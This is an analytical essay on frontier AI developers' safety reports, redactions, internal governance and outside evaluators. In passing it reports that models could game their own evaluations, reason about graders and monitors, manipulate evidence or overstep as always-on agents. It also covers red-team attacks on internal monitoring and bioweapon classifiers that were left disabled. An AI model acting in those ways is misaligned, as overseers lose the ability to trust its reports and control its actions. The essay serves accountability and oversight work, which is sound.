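The safety overview that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra is a good example of a short report. It has seven numbered findings and almost no figures, apart from a comparison based on more than 54,000 coding tasks. One finding, that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, is plainly bad news. Readers can't check OpenAI's conclusions from the overview alone, but they can quickly learn what to worry about and follow a link to the full system card.

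### Can a report be too long?

Anthropic's August report takes more than nine hours to read at three minutes a page. Few people will read all of it, and those who skim may miss what matters most. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* observes that most coverage led with the misalignment rating, although the most serious disclosure was in Section 4.

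Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not worked on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors used these platforms to rate the models' answers. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing alerted the company. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic later had a model search all 133 million conversations, which flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. People read the remaining 62 and found no clearly malicious use, though a handful had possible dual uses.

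The February report came out while the classifiers were still off, so anyone who relied on its rating for chemical and biological weapons was relying on partly disabled safeguards. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report. Anthropic has since raised the rating from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

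Defenders of long reports can argue that a short one would probably have left all this out. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming things it didn't have to. He also found the report hard to read. Both reactions seem right, because the detail makes the report valuable, but a reader shouldn't have to reach Section 4 to find the most serious incident. A developer could start the report with a one-page list of incidents and changes to ratings and rules, and still make the argument as long as it needs to be.

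A long report can still omit important things. Before publishing one report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and asked it to review the misalignment section. According to Clubic, the review took 24 minutes. The model found no statement that it thought the writers knew to be false. But it objected that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. It also objected that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

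The model was reviewing an argument about whether models like itself are safe, so its general approval is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Its specific objections are more useful because Anthropic could check them against its own records, and it accepted them. Readers now know that the report omits an incident, but they don't know what happened.

### What developers withhold

Developers usually withhold text for one of three reasons. A virology question might help an attacker, a description of monitoring might help a thief or a misaligned model avoid it, and training details might help a competitor. The commercial reason deserves the most suspicion, because it's easy to describe an embarrassing fact as commercially sensitive.

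In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. The misuse ground is slightly broader than it was in earlier reports. In both the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) and the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic referred to text that would "directly" increase this risk, but it omitted that word from the Mythos Preview report. The change may be only stylistic, but the newer wording would allow the company to remove text whose link to misuse is fairly remote.

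A careful reader can often see that something is missing. The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Its position suggests that it concerns security. The next appendix starts on the same page, so the public version doesn't show how much text Anthropic removed. Anthropic could probably have printed the title and a word count safely.

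SB 53 partly requires this. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

Readers can give more weight to an outside reviewer's conclusion if the reviewer has seen the text removed from the public report. In its updated review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR says that it saw a version containing five passages that are missing from the public one, and it tries to mark where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. Anthropic also asks its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

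Omissions are harder to detect than redactions because they leave no gap on the page. Readers can find some by comparing successive reports. If a developer gave the number of jailbreaks or monitoring alerts in the last report but not in the new one, readers should ask why.

### Late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model. xAI took about six weeks to publish its model card for Grok 4 that summer. A late report can't help people decide whether to use a model in its first weeks, and outside experts can't challenge the decision to release it until users already depend on the product.

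SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report at or before release. It exempts access provided mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company might argue that this exemption covers an experimental release, but the argument would be weak for a model in a popular consumer app.

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day the release began. Anthropic published a system card with Claude Opus 4.6 but planned to publish the separate sabotage report shortly after launch. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) dates that 53-page report to February 11, six days after the model came out. That delay seems acceptable for a supplementary argument if the system card already contains the main results and the reasons for release.

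Periodic reports have a different timing problem. Anthropic's August report came out on August 14 but covers events only up to July 15. Anthropic has become faster since the pilot, for which it stopped collecting most evidence on August 20, 2025, and published in October. But reports are six months apart and take another month to write, so if Anthropic started using a powerful new model internally the day after a report's coverage ended, the public might not hear of it for seven months, unless something else prompted Anthropic to disclose it. California's emergency office should hear earlier, since developers must normally send it a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

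### Corrections after release

OpenAI added six entries to the GPT-6 Astra change log in the card's first month. The changes were of very different kinds.

| Date | Change | What a reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| September 9 | More explanation of how the alignment tests relate to training, and of their limits | Reread the alignment conclusions |
| September 9 | Clearer definitions for reasoning about graders and monitors, new examples, and one comparison chart removed | Stop citing the old chart |
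| September 22 | Corrected HealthBench scores | Replace the old figures |
| September 22 | An appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Check which model each result covers |
| September 22 | Newer versions of some alignment tests, with Astra's results in an appendix | Avoid comparing old and new versions |
| September 29 | An appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra | Ask whether the original tests cover this use |

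The last entry may matter most for risk, although it isn't a correction. An always-on agent has more time and more opportunities to overstep than a model that answers one request. OpenAI says that dots build on existing capabilities. That is a reasonable argument for not repeating the capability tests, but a weaker one for relying on behavioural results from shorter tasks.

OpenAI says it removed the chart to reduce confusion, which may well be true, since the definitions had changed. But readers can't judge that from the log without an old copy of the card. A developer should keep every earlier version online so that people can see what it said on the day it made the decision.

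Outsiders currently fill part of this gap. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated copies of company documents and compares them. It found that when OpenAI changed its year-old GPT-5 system card page on September 5, 2026, it changed only links and references. Without the comparison, a reader who noticed the new version would have had to search the whole page for substantive changes.

Revisions also complicate outside reviews. In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report, along with an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR promised another update if the published changes affected its opinion. Anyone quoting METR's criticism therefore has to check which version of Anthropic's text it applies to. Anthropic's policy page already links to "redlines", copies of its Responsible Scaling Policy that mark every change from the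 previous version. Developers could do the same for system cards and risk reports.

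## Teams, time and authority inside the developer

A developer can report only what its staff had time to test and record, and a worrying result delays a release only if someone has the authority to act on it. That time and authority depend on how the company organises the work.

### Who does the work

In early 2025, OpenAI described a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams that work on safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that write usage policies, watch for misuse, act against it and pass on what they learn. Without this feedback, the people who design threat models would have to imagine how attackers behave.

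An assessment needs roughly the following skills, though one person may cover several of them.

| Role | Main task | A mistake this person should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeller | Works out how an actor could cause the harm and where the actor would get stuck | A test of a step that wouldn't have stopped the attacker |
| Domain scientist | Writes tasks and judges answers | An attack that works only because the target lacks its usual protections |
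| Evaluation engineer | Builds the test environment, runs the model and reads the logs | A variable name that gives away the answer |
| Red-teamer | Tries to defeat the safeguards | A jailbreak that gets past both refusals and classifiers |
| Safeguards and security staff | Build classifiers and monitoring, and protect the weights | A platform on which the classifiers are switched off |
| Policy and legal reviewer | Checks the work against the framework and the law | A product that the assessment doesn't cover |
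| Report writer | Turns the evidence into an argument | A summary that gives a different risk rating from the main text |

Most of the mistakes in the last column have happened at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Someone also has to coordinate this work. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity, to be responsible for evaluations, threat models and safeguards. Putting one person in charge of all three makes it easier to match the safeguards to the threats, but someone independent of that person then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this.

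The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give no headcount or budget for risk assessment. OpenAI's figure of a 77% rise in safety and alignment effort during 2026 doesn't show how many people worked on Astra's tests, because it is a growth rate and covers much more than assessment. Lists of contributors rarely show how long each person worked on each test.

The missing numbers matter because careful testing takes many hours of human work. A reviewer who reads 150 transcripts will probably catch a fault that affects 2% of runs, but at 20 minutes each, this takes 50 hours. Doing the same for ten tests takes 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks for one person. The transcript of a day-long cyberattack takes far more than 20 minutes to read.

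### What counts as adequate resources

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must clearly assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and must provide adequate resources.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, based mainly on the Code, that spells out what this could mean in practice. Each evaluation team would include people with at least one of three qualifications:

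- research or engineering experience, such as a relevant PhD or recognised publications;
- experience of developing a published, peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation for the risk in question;
- at least three years of applied work in a relevant field.

A team of virologists could meet this standard and still be unable to notice that a tool had crashed, so METR also asks for a mix of technical and domain expertise. That mix is probably more important than any of the credentials.

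Under the template, evaluators would also get a helpful-only model, the model's reasoning and raw outputs, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and help from engineers when something breaks. They would have time to design, debug, run and analyse each test, with more time for more serious risks and newer methods. METR also wants evaluators to know whether the developer spent at least one full-time working week on bringing out the model's abilities on complex agentic tasks.

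One week is a low minimum, because Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack on a browser, and a tester who ran such attempts one after another around the clock could fit in only five. It is still much easier to check than "adequate" time, since a company can call almost any schedule adequate. A simple improvement would be for the evaluators to state in the published report whether they had enough time and which tests they dropped or shortened.

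### A plausible calendar

The calendar below is invented, but it is realistic for a new flagship model.

| Weeks before release | Work | Where pressure falls |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Settle threat models, cut-offs and testing budgets | There is no model yet, so this is easy to postpone |
| 12 | Run automated tests on the first useful checkpoint; recruit people for slower studies | Low scores from an unfinished model may reassure managers too early |
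| 8 | Train a helpful-only version; start expert red-teaming | Product teams want the same computing power |
| 5 | Give outside testers a near-final version; attack the safeguards | Further training can make the results out of date |
| 3 | Rerun tests on the final version; read transcripts | Delays in training use up this time |
| 2 | Send the findings to the people who review them | Reviewers may have to start before the last tests finish |
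| 1 | Decide on release; finish the report | Customers and partners may already expect a launch date |
| 0 | Release the model and publish | Last-minute edits can introduce errors |
| After release | Review incidents and correct the report | The staff have moved on to the next model |

The schedule is most vulnerable after the final version is ready. In this calendar, the team has two weeks between starting the last tests and the week of the decision. If training overruns by ten days and the launch date stays the same, the team has only four days to test the model that customers will use.

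Earlier testing helps, but the developer has to time it well. METR suggests lighter tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) doubles. It also suggests testing after each phase of fine-tuning, and before a new team gets access or the model gets new tools.

Testing a model only when its cumulative training compute doubles leaves a long gap at the end of the run. If a run lasts 96 days and uses computing power at a steady rate, the last four doublings fall on days 12, 24, 48 and 96. The model would then go untested between days 48 and 96, when it is most capable. A developer should therefore also test at fixed intervals, such as every two weeks.

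### Evidence of rushed testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both sides had a point. An automated test that once took a week may now take an hour, and a small update needs less study than GPT-4 did. Automation helps much less with expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, which are the methods most likely to find a danger that nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI made the same trade-off in its Preparedness Framework that month, saying that more frequent releases called for evaluations that scale, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them.

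In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. That was a sensible response to poor elicitation, but a longer interval also gives a model more time to improve between tests, so it works only if large jumps in capability trigger extra tests.

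Time is still short for some testers: Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's delays in 2026 show that a developer can move a launch date. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its own researchers had raised, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* noted that the announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, a particularly bad time commercially.

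But these delays followed a bad finding. They don't show that a team gets more time when it has found nothing but hasn't finished looking, which is more common. Security measures can also slow testing. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, described the August measures as tighter restrictions on testing the model. A model that seems more dangerous needs a more secure test environment, so the schedule needs extra time for the models that people most want to release.

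### Who recommends, who decides, who can stop a release

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block or reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but their approval is required only in some cases |
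| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Not specified | One or more of three internal councils | Not specified |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final say within the group. The leaders can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster". A member who keeps objecting therefore can't block a release and might not be reappointed.

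The board is the stronger check because it can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but its remit covers the whole company. In September 2026, a researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation joined the Foundation's board and this committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, where, according to the Foundation's announcement, he is an observer without a vote.

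OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU Code, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk. The framework doesn't make clear whether those directors could stop a European release that the American leadership had approved.

At Anthropic, subject experts write the risk report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final determination. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two disagree. The officer also approves individual decisions on development and release, interprets the policy, checks that the work has enough resources and receives complaints about violations. This gives one member of staff a lot of power, because the officer both applies the policy and helps judge whether the company has followed it.

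Anthropic's executives normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. Explicit approval from the board and the Trust is required only when marginal risk plays a "major role" in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that the company's models add little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous. A veto is useful here because almost any company can make that argument, but the policy doesn't specify who judges whether its role was major.

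Since April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a risk report, the choice of reviewers needs its approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These changes keep the Trust better informed, but they don't let it block an ordinary release. Its main leverage is still its power to appoint directors.

Google's February 2025 framework named three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework joined them with "and/or", so a reader couldn't tell which of them had to agree or which would prevail in a dispute.

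At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide on releases are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Somebody has to weigh benefits against risks, so this isn't wrong in itself. But a board that hears about a release afterwards and objects to it would have to withdraw a product from paying customers, which is much harder than delaying one.

### AI models as evaluators

Developers increasingly use AI models in these assessments to grade answers, read transcripts, simulate tools and search logs, mainly because people don't have enough time to do all of this work. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its capabilities are measured, but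 didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic expects this reliance to grow. It plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. It also recommends to the industry that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research, analyses of threats from AI should take seriously the possibility that models have manipulated much of the key evidence. The principle is right, but it seems odd to wait for that threshold, because a less capable model could still mislabel a few transcripts.

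A developer can test an AI grader by planting known faults in the work it grades. If the grader catches all 50 planted faults, its true miss rate is probably below about 6% (3 divided by 50). This test works well for honest mistakes but less well if the grader recognises the planted cases, so the developer should make them from real transcripts and have people recheck some of the work the grader passed. A grader from a different developer would also help, because it is less likely to share the tested model's blind spots or loyalties.

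Mythos 5 took 24 minutes to check a section of Anthropic's August risk report against internal records, a task that would have taken a person days. A developer could run such a review on every draft, while there is still time to fix the text. But Anthropic chose the model, the instructions and the documents. The check would be stronger if the developer published the instructions along with the full response, and also used a model it hadn't trained.

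### Can employees judge their employer's product?

Employees have reasons to want a favourable result. Many own shares, their colleagues have worked on the model for months, and a delay may help a competitor. These incentives can affect the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose a team makes six small choices about a test, such as how many tokens to allow and which failed runs to exclude, and each lowers the score by two points. Each choice may look reasonable, but together they lower the score by 12 points, which is more than the sampling error on many tests.

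But employees can do things that outsiders usually can't, such as compare every checkpoint, train a helpful-only version, read unedited reasoning and ask the person who built the training environment what a strange result means. OpenAI's own staff found the leaked hint in its protein test and the missing protections in its browser test. Giving all the work to outsiders would remove much of the bias but also a lot of the skill, so it makes more sense to keep the insiders and limit the harm from their bias.

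One remedy is to separate reporting lines, so that the people who assess a model don't report to the people who want to ship it. Banks often give their chief risk officer direct access to the board. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises this for its assessors in its framework. Anthropic does apply the idea to complaints. Staff can raise a possible violation with an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member.

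Whistleblower channels are better developed. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect the people who make them and updates the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. In March 2026 it published a new version of its procedure, which also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. It has promised that non-disparagement agreements won't stop anyone from raising safety concerns. At OpenAI, employees can report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework and request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

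California's SB 53 bans retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a substantial danger to the public or a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous reporting channel. Engineers in other jobs who notice problems have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers lawbreaking. Signatories of the EU Code must also protect whistleblowers.

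These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. Most disputes in risk assessment are about judgement, such as whether two hardened targets count as "many" or whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An evaluator who thinks the company made the wrong judgement may have no violation to report. Anthropic's annual outside compliance review has the same limit, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions.

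Recorded dissent is more useful for such disputes. Anthropic sends internal criticism of a risk report to the executives who decide, and then to the board and the Trust. It also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so there is a fair chance that someone who knows better will notice a misleading passage. OpenAI records the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, but its framework doesn't mention minority opinions. OpenAI could let each member attach a written objection and send these to the Safety and Security Committee before the release.

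## Outside testers, reviewers and graders

Employees can object to a decision inside the company, but the public needs to hear from people who don't work for the developer. These outsiders have very different levels of access. Testers can use the model, reviewers see the developer's argument and some of the evidence behind it, and graders work mostly from public documents.

### What testers can see

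Testers include two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also include private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with the two government bodies led to improvements in its systems.

Outside testers' access varies a lot, even for the same model. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio had a helpful-only version for some tests, Apollo had three days with a near-final version, and AISI lacked up to 80% of the reasoning summaries on long cyberattacks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make such differences easier to describe.

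| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see some internal values, or train the model on their own data | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its tests and how well its filters work | A significant jump in capability |
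| AL3 | White-box: testers can see and change the model's internal activity | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and red-teaming transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Access to helpful-only models or earlier checkpoints, or with classifiers switched off, still counts as black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's outputs. A tester with all of these permissions and one with only the customer version could both be at AL1. For biology tests, this difference in permissions probably matters more than moving up to AL2, so a report should list them as well as the level.

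Deeper access makes rare behaviour much easier to find. Suppose a model is asked whether it made a mistake, must answer yes or no, and gives the false answer once in 10,000 times. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the false answer. A tester who can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer could find it with one question. Reading probabilities works much less well for long tasks, where a model can reach the same bad outcome in countless ways.

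Developers worry that such access could help someone copy the model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site, as other industries do with sensitive material.

Time is often the tighter limit on outside testers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Testers with more time should keep a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version of the model.

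Testers also benefit from knowing what the developer found. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is easy to give and reveals no secrets, but the tester has to take it on trust.

Developers can also limit what testers publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can apply to evidence that readers need, because a training detail may be both a trade secret and the reason for a worrying result.

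### From access to a published finding

METR studied research speed at Anthropic, in a process that Anthropic started earlier in 2026, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it model access and tokens.

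Anthropic could then redact any non-public information from the draft. It left METR's main conclusions about risk intact but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

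This is much better than a silent redaction, because readers know which conclusions they can't check. But they still have to trust METR's judgement, even though much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team disagreed about some points. Anthropic could show the same evidence to a second evaluator, which would publish only whether it reached the same conclusions. That would give readers an independent check without revealing the trade secrets.

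### Reviewing the developer's argument

A reviewer of a risk report judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and might not use the model at all. Anthropic selects the reviewers of its reports, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR reviewed at least three sections of Anthropic's two full risk reports in 2026, and the amount of information it had varied widely.

In May, METR criticised the February report's argument on automated research. The argument relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, though METR had seen some of this evidence in other joint work. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

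The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the misalignment section of the August report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its argument follows from the stated facts, but they can't easily notice missing facts. Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal records, had already found that this section left out the most informative incident.

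Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. That's reassuring about this review, but a company's veto makes its published reviews hard to interpret as a group. Suppose reviewers privately write five favourable reviews and five unfavourable ones, and the company blocks four of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see six reviews, five of them favourable. There's no sign that Anthropic has done this, and METR's critical review in May was published, but readers can't tell how many reviews have been withheld.

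METR had far more information for its November review, including a private version of the August report and extensive internal data on research speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high. The disagreement over the threshold still matters because a company that dates the crossing too late will also delay its precautions.

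Outsiders can also test a fact that an argument relies on. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's argument about misalignment depends on catching harmful actions, so attacking the monitoring may be more useful than another careful reading of the report.

### Grading from public documents

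The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the widest range of companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine developers up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards rather than against the other companies.

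| Developer | Overall grade and score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
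| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The overall grade is a poor guide to how well a company assesses catastrophic risk, because only 6 of the 37 indicators concern risk assessment. Others include watermarking, user privacy and military use. On risk assessment alone, the three leading companies all get a C+, though the institute places OpenAI slightly ahead for its broader tests and its use of outside testers.

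Small differences in score also mean little. OpenAI is 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind. If two of the seven experts had graded Google DeepMind one full letter higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.29, which would have put it ahead of OpenAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. Taking part is one of the indicators, so the index partly measures a company's willingness to talk to the institute, but this can't explain most of the gap. The institute also urges DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, and the experts have very little to grade when a company lacks one.

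A more serious limit is that graders know only what companies have disclosed. Anthropic got the highest overall grade in July, then revealed in August that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off on its human-feedback platforms for 11 months. The graders could not have found this in public documents.

Graders can still notice problems in a company's rules. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company. That was good advice, because in the same month OpenAI described a model that had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. The institute also wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, a weakness that anyone can find by reading the company's framework.

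### The promise of embedded evaluators

An outsider who tests only the finished model misses what happens earlier in development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which outsiders can't learn about by prompting the model. For example, they can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

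On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

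Accenture was an awkward first choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic wrote in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic as a client might not hurt it much, but a harsh report could still damage a growing part of its business.

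The terms of publication were also in dispute. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, although Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. Anthropic had reportedly softened its position by October 8.

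A week later, Anthropic announced three levels of access, which Soni describes in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR has the highest level, which adds access similar to an employee's.

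OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests |
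| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Works on site |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

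METR will look for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, so it is closer to technical help than to a public check.

### Does OpenAI's scheme keep the promise?

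Critics say OpenAI's new safety program falls short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

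The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the scheme because the partners are credible and OpenAI joined voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

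The rule about internal-only models seems the most damaging restriction. Embedded evaluation is valuable largely because models can cause harm before release, but this rule stops Transluce from publishing its results on the models that the public knows least about. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them.

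Apollo's rule about conversations is easier to defend. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it confirms the claim independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours without letting it hide that a question remains open. But Apollo must involve OpenAI when other employees approach it, which could stop that engineer from speaking.

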